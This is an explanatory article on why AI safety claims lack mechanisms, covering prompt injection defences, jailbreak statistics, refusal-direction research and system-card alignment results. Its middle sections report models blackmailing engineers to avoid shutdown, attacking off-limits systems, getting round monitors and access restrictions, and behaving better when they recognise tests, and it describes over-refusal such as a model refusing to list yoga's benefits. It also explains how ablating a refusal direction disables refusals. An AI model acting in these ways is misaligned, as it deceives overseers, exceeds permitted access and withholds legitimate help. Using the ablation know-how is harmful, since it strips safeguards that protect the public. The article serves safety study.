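# Why safety claims about language models rarely come with mechanisms, and what that costs

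## Observed robustness and explained robustness

Large language models are programs that continue text, and they run chatbots, coding assistants and "agents", which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Developers add defences to keep a model from giving dangerous help or obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in material the model reads. To test a defence, people usually attack it, count how often they get through, and report a low number. That number doesn't explain why the attacks failed. A defence has observed robustness if it held up in the tests that people ran but nobody has a tested account of why. It has explained robustness if it held up and researchers have a tested account of why it works and when it should stop working.

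Two defences against prompt injection illustrate the difference. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic commissioned an outside test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", which lets the agent work without asking its user to approve each step. The testers used 72 attack scenarios withheld from Anthropic. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted the finding that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. He hoped it was true and asked for more independent confirmation.

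The other defence is CaMeL, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025 and based on an earlier idea of Willison's. It divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the agent's steps and the tools it will use. The other reads the untrusted material but cannot alter that program, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection against agents.

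CaMeL's design shows what would break it: a user request that an attacker has already tampered with, a bug in the interpreter, or a policy that permits a harmful flow of data. The count of 720 blocked attempts doesn't show what would break auto mode, even though blocking all attacks sounds stronger than blocking nearly all. The first example came from an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who published an attack on 26 August 2026. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three and four of five. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

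### Models, attacks and tests

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, which developers use to teach a model to refuse certain requests, among other things. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the activations change with each input. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, to continue a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can therefore fine-tune a defence into a model and see the model's behaviour improve without knowing what changed inside it.

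A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. For both, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the defence was meant to prevent.

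That rate depends heavily on who is attacking. In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attacker designs or optimises attacks against the particular defence, often by trying one and revising it based on the response.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose that a defence fails on a fraction p of inputs and that testers draw n inputs independently. The defence withstands each one with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, the defence is very unlikely to withstand them all. The conventional cut-off for this probability is 5%, so the upper bound on p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

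If an event has not occurred in n trials, the "rule of three" puts its rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read of operations with no recorded complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For a defence with no failures in 1,000 trials, the rule gives a failure rate below about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

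The bound applies to the failure rate, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against reading it as a limit of three events in a future sample. If the true rate were 0.3%, a second batch of 1,000 trials would produce more than three failures about 35% of the time.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common jailbreak test sets hold 100 to 500 prompts. A model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate as high as 3% if the set has 100 prompts, or 0.6% if it has 500. Deployed models process billions of queries a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

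They would also need the trials to be independent, which they often are not. The auto mode test consisted of 72 scenarios with ten runs each. Treating the 720 runs as separate draws gives a bound of about 0.4%, but ten runs of one scenario provide little evidence about untested scenarios. Treating each scenario as one draw gives a bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios that would produce a failure within ten runs.

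Figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that the outcomes of repeated attempts can be strongly correlated. VentureBeat took them from the model's system card, the developer's release report on its tests, risks and safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 98% after only twenty. Presumably some targets failed early and others resisted all 200 attempts.

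A more serious limit is that a bound on the failure rate holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. In the same figures, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.5%. On the graphical interface, the rate for one attempt was about twelve times that bound. Both numbers are correct, because changing the setting changed how the inputs were drawn.

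Better statistics can help predict the risks of a large deployment from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query elicits a harmful answer, which is often above zero even when the one answer a tester sees is safe. They then used the ten riskiest test queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of scale: if one query stays at or below a given level of risk with probability q, then at least one of n queries exceeds that level with probability 1 − qⁿ. For q = 99.9% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. Both methods still require the test queries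 to represent those in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, and their misuse forecasts concern only attackers who do not adapt.

A test estimates the average failure rate over inputs the testers chose how to sample, but an attacker searches for a single input that works. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets through. A test of 1,000 random phrasings will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the resulting upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate will be correct. But the bound will be useless for predicting whether an attacker who learns from each attempt will find a phrasing that works.

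Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. AgentDojo's static attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Only the method of choosing the inputs had changed. Many other published defences have failed in the same way.

Rehberger's result is therefore compatible with the clean test of auto mode. Three successes in five runs are enough to prove that a working attack exists, but they are nearly useless for estimating its success rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

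### What counts as a mechanism

If more trials cannot close this gap, knowing how the defence works might. Such knowledge would describe a mechanism. The philosophy of science paper *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", from some set-up to an end state. Its main examples are biological. In one, a nerve cell releases molecules that cross to the next cell and bind to its receptors, which changes that cell's voltage. Each step produces the next, and an account with a step that nobody can fill in is only a sketch.

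Two features of this definition matter for defences. First, a mechanism's description includes its set-up conditions, so it also covers when the mechanism should stop. If the receptors are removed, for example, the signal ends there. Second, an experimenter can test the description by altering one part and observing whether the end state changes as expected.

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean how a neural network's activations, and the operations on them, are organised so that together they produce a behaviour. A defence's mechanism can also be outside the network. Most of CaMeL's is in the software around the models, where an engineer can read it line by line.

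A correlation does not establish a mechanism. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, but a probe could later detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. The probe found a reliable sign of the trigger. Researchers can only learn which parts of the model turn that sign into insecure code by changing the activations and seeing whether the code changes.

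A plausible story also falls short of a mechanism, and this is harder to notice because the story has the form of an explanation. The rationale for Prompt Sandwiching was that injected text succeeds by distracting the model from the user's task, so repeating the task after the untrusted text should bring the model back to it. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could succeed without competing with the user's task, and extra emphasis on the task did not stop those attacks.

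In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes and that amino acids line up in the right order by fitting into them. The proposal specified the parts and what they did, and it fit the evidence of the time, but it was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where cells make proteins, turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA was very different, and similar holes could hardly produce different proteins. Machamer and colleagues distinguish accounts of how something possibly, plausibly or actually works. They observe that a false account can make a phenomenon just as intelligible as a true one, so the fact that an explanation makes sense is poor evidence that it is true.

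### Five grades of support

The following scale sorts the support for a claim that a defence works. It is specific to this reference and not a standard in the field.

1. Static tests: the defence held against a fixed set of known attacks.
2. Adaptive tests: attackers designed or optimised attacks against this defence, and it held.
3. A causal account confirmed by intervention: researchers identified the parts that produce the protection, changed them, and saw the protection change as expected.
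4. An account that predicted new successes and failures: researchers stated in advance which attacks the defence would stop and which would get through, and tests bore them out.
5. A guarantee under stated assumptions: an argument covers every attack of a defined class, provided that the listed assumptions hold.

Grades 1 and 2 are observed robustness. Explained robustness begins at grade 3, if the account also covers when the protection is expected to fail. The grade required for a given use is set in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for that use.

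The strength of a Grade 2 result depends on the attacker. Anthropic tested the browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and reported an attack success rate of 1.4% with its improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. This is much better evidence than a static score, but it covers only one automated attacker. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. In their view, passing a test means only that the test failed to show that the defence is broken.

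The step from grade 3 to grade 4 is larger than it looks. Barez and colleagues caution that changing a behaviour by intervening on a model is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism precisely. The intervention may have found only one of several pathways, and it may not carry over to another model or setting. Predictions about untried attacks test for both problems. Unlike an explanation fitted to existing results, these predictions can fail, and a failure is useful because it prompts researchers to find which part of the account was wrong.

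Grade 5 is familiar from cryptography, where a typical security claim covers all possible attackers within stated limits on computing power. No comparable claim exists for language models themselves. CaMeL comes close, but only for which tools an agent may call and where data may flow. CaMeL's policies constrain the agent's observable actions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes, so the protection does not rest solely on the model's ability to resist hostile instructions. A poisoned web page may well mislead the model that reads it, but that model still cannot add a step to the program, and the interpreter will still refuse any data transfer that the policy forbids.

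## Why most safety claims come without a mechanism

CaMeL's designers can explain how its protection works because they built each part of it. A model's refusals, by contrast, come from training, which doesn't show developers what changed inside the model.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

Training can also change behaviour that developers weren't trying to change. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reasons in writing before it answers, and OpenAI monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control what its chain of thought looks like might be able to hide things from the monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this ability, in which the model is given instructions such as to alternate between capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words),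 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for results that score well. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

OpenAI investigated because the change was unwelcome. A developer has less reason to investigate an unexplained change that makes a model look safer.

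Researchers who do look for a mechanism can use interpretability tools, which relate a model's activations to concepts that people understand. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows that this takes a lot of work and gives only partial answers. Anthropic tested the model on 100 honeypots, which are staged scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so it might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

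Anthropic's researchers looked for features, patterns of activation that tend to accompany a recognisable topic. During training, features for fake and fictional content became more active on honeypots. The researchers suppressed fourteen features, including these and similar ones, and measured the effect of each. In every case the model remarked on tests less often. In some cases it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features equally strongly caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the misbehaviour wasn't simply the result of damage to the model.

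This is causal evidence, but it is far from a mechanism. The same interventions caused no misbehaviour in a set of scenarios about financial crime. Without interventions, the features only weakly predicted when an earlier version of the model would misbehave. Researchers also had to tune the strength of the interventions by trial and error, because weak ones had no effect and strong ones made the model incoherent. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanisms involved.

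The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios with no intervention, so test recognition probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, on the grounds that safety had also improved in parts of the evaluation where the model could not have known it was being tested. Researchers disagree about whether partial answers like these are worth the effort, and the field's publishing practices give them little incentive to look for them.

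### What papers are rewarded for

In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, that papers often presented speculation as explanation and failed to identify where their gains came from. Researchers would propose several changes at once and report the total improvement, when sometimes only one change mattered. One example was batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. Later work suggested this was wrong, but other researchers had already repeated it as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected reviewers let strong results excuse weak arguments.

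In a paper about a defence, a strong result is a low attack success rate. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) studies attackers who fine-tune a company's model on harmful examples to weaken its refusals. The defence trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering, and then to check its answer as it writes. On Llama 2 7B, one type of disguised request succeeded 1.7% of the time on average with this defence, compared with 63.6% with an earlier defence, Booster.

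The paper does offer a partial explanation of why the defence works. Disguised harmful requests and harmless ones formed separate clusters in the model's internal representations, contrary to Jiang and Pan's expectations, so they built a defence to exploit that separation. Requests disguised as role play succeeded 7.5% of the time with the first of its two checks alone, 32.8% with the second alone and 7.2% with both, so the first check matters more. But the clusters are only a correlation, and they don't establish that the trained model uses them when it refuses.

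NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses its limitations. Jiang and Pan answered no. They wrote that their main limitation was the lack of a theoretical guarantee that the defence works, but that this was "very common in LLM and deep learning works", so they left out a limitations section. They also left out error bars, saying that the improvements were large, repeating the experiments was expensive, and single runs were standard practice.

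The answers are candid and describe the norm accurately. A theoretical guarantee would be grade 5 support, which hardly anyone expects for a language model. But authors could offer evidence that falls between a guarantee and a table of attack success rates, and the checklist does little to encourage this. None of its sixteen questions is about whether authors tested why their method works. The closest is a suggestion, in the guidance on limitations, to reflect on the factors that influence performance.

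### Bundled changes, short schedules and secrecy

Companies combine changes on a much larger scale than academics do. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to improvements throughout training, from the mix of text in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. To measure what each change contributed, it would need ablations, which are training runs that leave a change out. With ten changes, leaving out one at a time takes ten extra runs. Testing every combination, in case some changes work only together, takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, which is infeasible for a frontier model. Developers can run ablations on smaller models, or on a short final stage of training, but they have to assume the results carry over to the full training run.

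Outside testers also have little time. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. In a few days, testers can count failures but have little chance of explaining them. Time is short inside companies too. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had relied heavily on the model to debug its own evaluations. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk in that case, but warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

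Outside researchers can't easily make up for this, because developers publish little about their training. Anthropic covers everything done to Opus 4.6 after its initial training in one short paragraph, which names two broad families of technique. OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques" but reveals little about them, except that automated attackers generated some of the training data. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. OpenAI keeps an internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. But readers then can't tell whether a developer has no explanation or is keeping one private.

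### What system cards offer as evidence

For most outsiders, the system card is the main evidence that a new model is safe. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was "better aligned" than Sol, that is, better at doing what its developer and users intend. The card reports these comparisons, among others:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
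|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, without a policy on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
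| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Critics soon objected that results like these couldn't support the claim. Astra's perfect scores came in the more contrived tests, where a model could most easily guess it was being watched. In the simulation, which OpenAI built from 54,218 real coding tasks by its employees, serious flags fell only by half. This pattern could appear if the model had learned where it would get caught, or if training had suppressed particular kinds of misbehaviour one by one without removing their common cause.

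The card contains evidence for the first suspicion. Apollo found that at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The flags in the coding simulation came from a monitor that relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI had found that Astra's chains of thought were less revealing than Sol's. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

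The AI Security Institute's results are harder to interpret. It put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the Institute didn't tell Astra whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the Institute ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. These results look very different from the zero in OpenAI's own hacking test. But Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the Institute didn't know how much this affected its behavior.

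OpenAI revised the card on 9 September. According to the change log, the alignment section now explained how the tests related to training and said more about their limitations: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI kept its alignment claim but added a sentence about these limitations to the claim's summary, which in the original overview had ended by reporting that the flags had halved.

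The revised card answers part of the criticism. OpenAI built several of the tests after it finished training Astra. It did not create honeypots in training to target the hacking test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test, but this doesn't rule out test recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

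The card gives good evidence that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in the settings OpenAI tried. Even the smallest counts, 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, are too far apart to be explained by chance. The reason for the improvement is still unknown, and it affects what users should expect. Better judgement should carry over to unfamiliar work, but if Astra has learned to recognise tests, the improvement should shrink when nothing suggests a test.

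Anthropic tried to separate these two possibilities in an experiment on Sonnet 4.5. The result was inconclusive, but it gave a rough idea of how much might depend on test recognition: up to nine percentage points on one set of scenarios and nothing measurable on another. OpenAI's alignment section offers weaker evidence on this question than Anthropic's older card because it relies on Astra's behaviour and on another model's reading of Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that such readings don't establish causes.

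Models will probably keep recognising when they are being tested. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic said it had chosen not to publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the tests so often that the company didn't trust the results to be representative. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

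### A search for the cause: *Teaching Claude Why*

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models across the industry, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did extreme things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause.

They had three hypotheses. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Training for other purposes, such as improving its capabilities, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. When acting as an agent, the model might therefore have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, from text that includes plenty of science fiction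 about dangerous AI.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Misbehaviour fell when they trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories didn't focus on blackmail or the other test scenarios. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats used in safety training brought a small further improvement, although the tools were of no use in those chats.

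Their evidence against the other two hypotheses was that reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvements, and that alignment kept getting better as training continued. This seems weaker against the second hypothesis than the first, because the runs used environments that target harmlessness, and the second hypothesis is that training for other purposes causes the problem.

The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still made the right choice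 but was more likely to explain it in terms of its values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly 85 million tokens of such data.

A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as one 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests. The smaller dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. The model trained on the smaller dataset also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

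That broader assessment shows what is wrong with training on the test. Blackmail was one symptom of a wider problem, and the blackmail test was useful because its score gave evidence about situations that nobody had tested. After training on near-copies of the test, a model can score well because it has learned how to act in that kind of scenario. The score is then little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations, and developers have lost the warning that alerted them to the problem.

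Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it and Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios before release. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its good results on honeypots therefore had at least two possible explanations besides general good conduct: it recognised tests, and it had been trained on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak.

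Some of their account is still conjecture. They think the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Their evidence is that misbehaviour went back up to 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This shows that the quality of the answers matters, but rewriting can change many things about an answer besides its reasoning.

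Unlike most safety claims, the hypothesis led to a successful prediction. If Claude benefits from learning the reasons for good behaviour, training on documents about its constitution should help too. In one experiment, training on such documents and positive stories about AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, and they are unsure what the stories need to contain. Their stories showed characters with good "mental health", but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

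All of these experiments changed the training data and measured the resulting behaviour. They are good evidence about which data matters, but they don't show what changed inside the model. The lesson also seems incomplete, since even Opus 4.5 gives somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what these techniques will do in new settings.

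## Refusal training

Several groups have tried to find out what changes inside a model when it learns to refuse, and their answers are specific enough to test.

A newly pretrained model, or base model, will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers fine-tune it to refuse such requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and the examples for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and receives a higher reward for those people prefer. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward. All three methods specify what the model should write, but not how it should tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

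OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and Anthropic described Claude v1.3 as safer and harder to attack. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested both models on 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. When the requests were undisguised, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude to none, which is observed robustness of the weakest grade.

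### Two explanations from behaviour

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why refusals fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would conflict with the first two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as encoded text, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

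They designed new attacks from these ideas and then changed the part that was supposed to make the attacks work. On GPT-4, an attack that set instruction-following against refusal succeeded on 25% of the requests, but on none when they reversed its instructions. Mismatched generalisation also implies that a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one encoding, and 91% of its answers were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers 34% of the time.

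For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The strongest attacks together succeeded on 96% of 317 further requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The researchers didn't look at these further requests until they had collected the data. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. That training gave no protection against the other attacks.

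The new attacks worked, but Wei and colleagues called their confirmation indirect because both models were closed and they could not inspect the training or the activations. Their account is also limited, since it explains why refusals fail but not how a model produces them.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. A model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The researchers measured how much the two versions' probabilities differed at each position in a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

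Some arithmetic shows why this matters. The probability that a model gives the harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the answer's first token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero too, and the model does well on any test that counts harmful answers. But the second factor may not have changed, in which case little prevents the model from completing the harmful answer if something gets it past the first token.

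Ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't naturally start complying with a harmful request and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is hardly ever penalised there. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model had no safety training, but when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a few words of refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

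If shallowness causes the failures, deeper training should reduce them. The researchers fine-tuned the chat version further on 256 examples, many of which start as a harmful answer and switch to a refusal within the first hundred tokens. They then ran three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
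| Optimised suffix, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, third test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Every attack succeeded less often after the new training, and the model stayed about as useful on ordinary requests. The improvement was smallest against optimised suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm adjusts until the model complies. These still worked nearly one time in five. The algorithm usually adjusts them to make an agreeable opening more likely, which is the weakness that the new training repaired. An attacker who knew about the training would presumably optimise the suffix for something else.

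*Safety Alignment* studied models with seven billion weights, but later work has found the same association with another training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training increased the suppression of unsafe text well into an answer (tokens 20 to 100) from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged across three models. The models also resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer better than models with standard training did. The paper calls this deeper suppression a mechanistic explanation of the resistance, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the training could have caused both without one causing the other.

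Qi and colleagues' account also explains why further fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. When they trained Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The first few tokens again changed most. Fine-tuning on a common, harmless summarisation dataset also raised Llama 2's rate, to 23.4%, although Gemma's hardly changed.

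They reasoned that holding the first five tokens close to their original probabilities should protect the model. With this constraint, the rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9% after training on harmful examples, and 3.2% instead of 23.4% after training on the summarisation data. This result and the deeper training together give the account grade 3 support. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the constraint on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

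### The refusal direction

Qi and colleagues studied a model's output probabilities. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the activations that produce those probabilities, using 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the activations for each kind at a point between the request and the answer. The refusal direction is the difference r = μ − ν, where μ is the mean for harmful requests and ν is the mean for harmless ones.

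Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests produce (5, 5) and (5, 7), so their mean is (5, 6). Two harmless requests produce (2, 1) and (2, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). The refusal direction is then r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so an arrow of length 1 in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the direction in any activation is the activation's component along this arrow, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful request at (5, 5) and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for the harmless one at (2, 1).

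Removing the direction means subtracting this component. The harmful request moves to (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the harmless one moves to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so there is no longer any difference between them. Adding the direction means adding r itself, which moves the harmless request from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful request started. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions still carry the rest of each request's content, so the model can still understand and answer both.

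Arditi and colleagues tested both removing the direction and adding it. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. They refused even harmless requests when the direction was added. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the damage was fairly specific to refusal. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, where scores fell consistently.

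This is causal evidence about how refusal works. That understanding did not by itself make refusal harder to defeat, and the evidence also gave anyone with a model's weights an easy way to switch off most of its refusals.

Some results are harder to explain with a single refusal direction. In one test, the altered version of Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time without its developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, but only 4.4% of the time with them. Something besides the refusal direction was apparently still preventing harmful answers.

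Arditi and colleagues also examined why an optimised suffix works. In a small Qwen model, one suffix made the refusal direction about as weak on harmful requests as it was on harmless ones, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The suffix worked through attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the request, but the suffix shifted their attention to itself. The researchers noted that they had studied only one suffix in one model. They also didn't know what the direction represented, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal.

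### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. They found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts also controls refusal. Removing one of their optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than removing the difference-of-means direction, which had apparently mixed refusal with something else.

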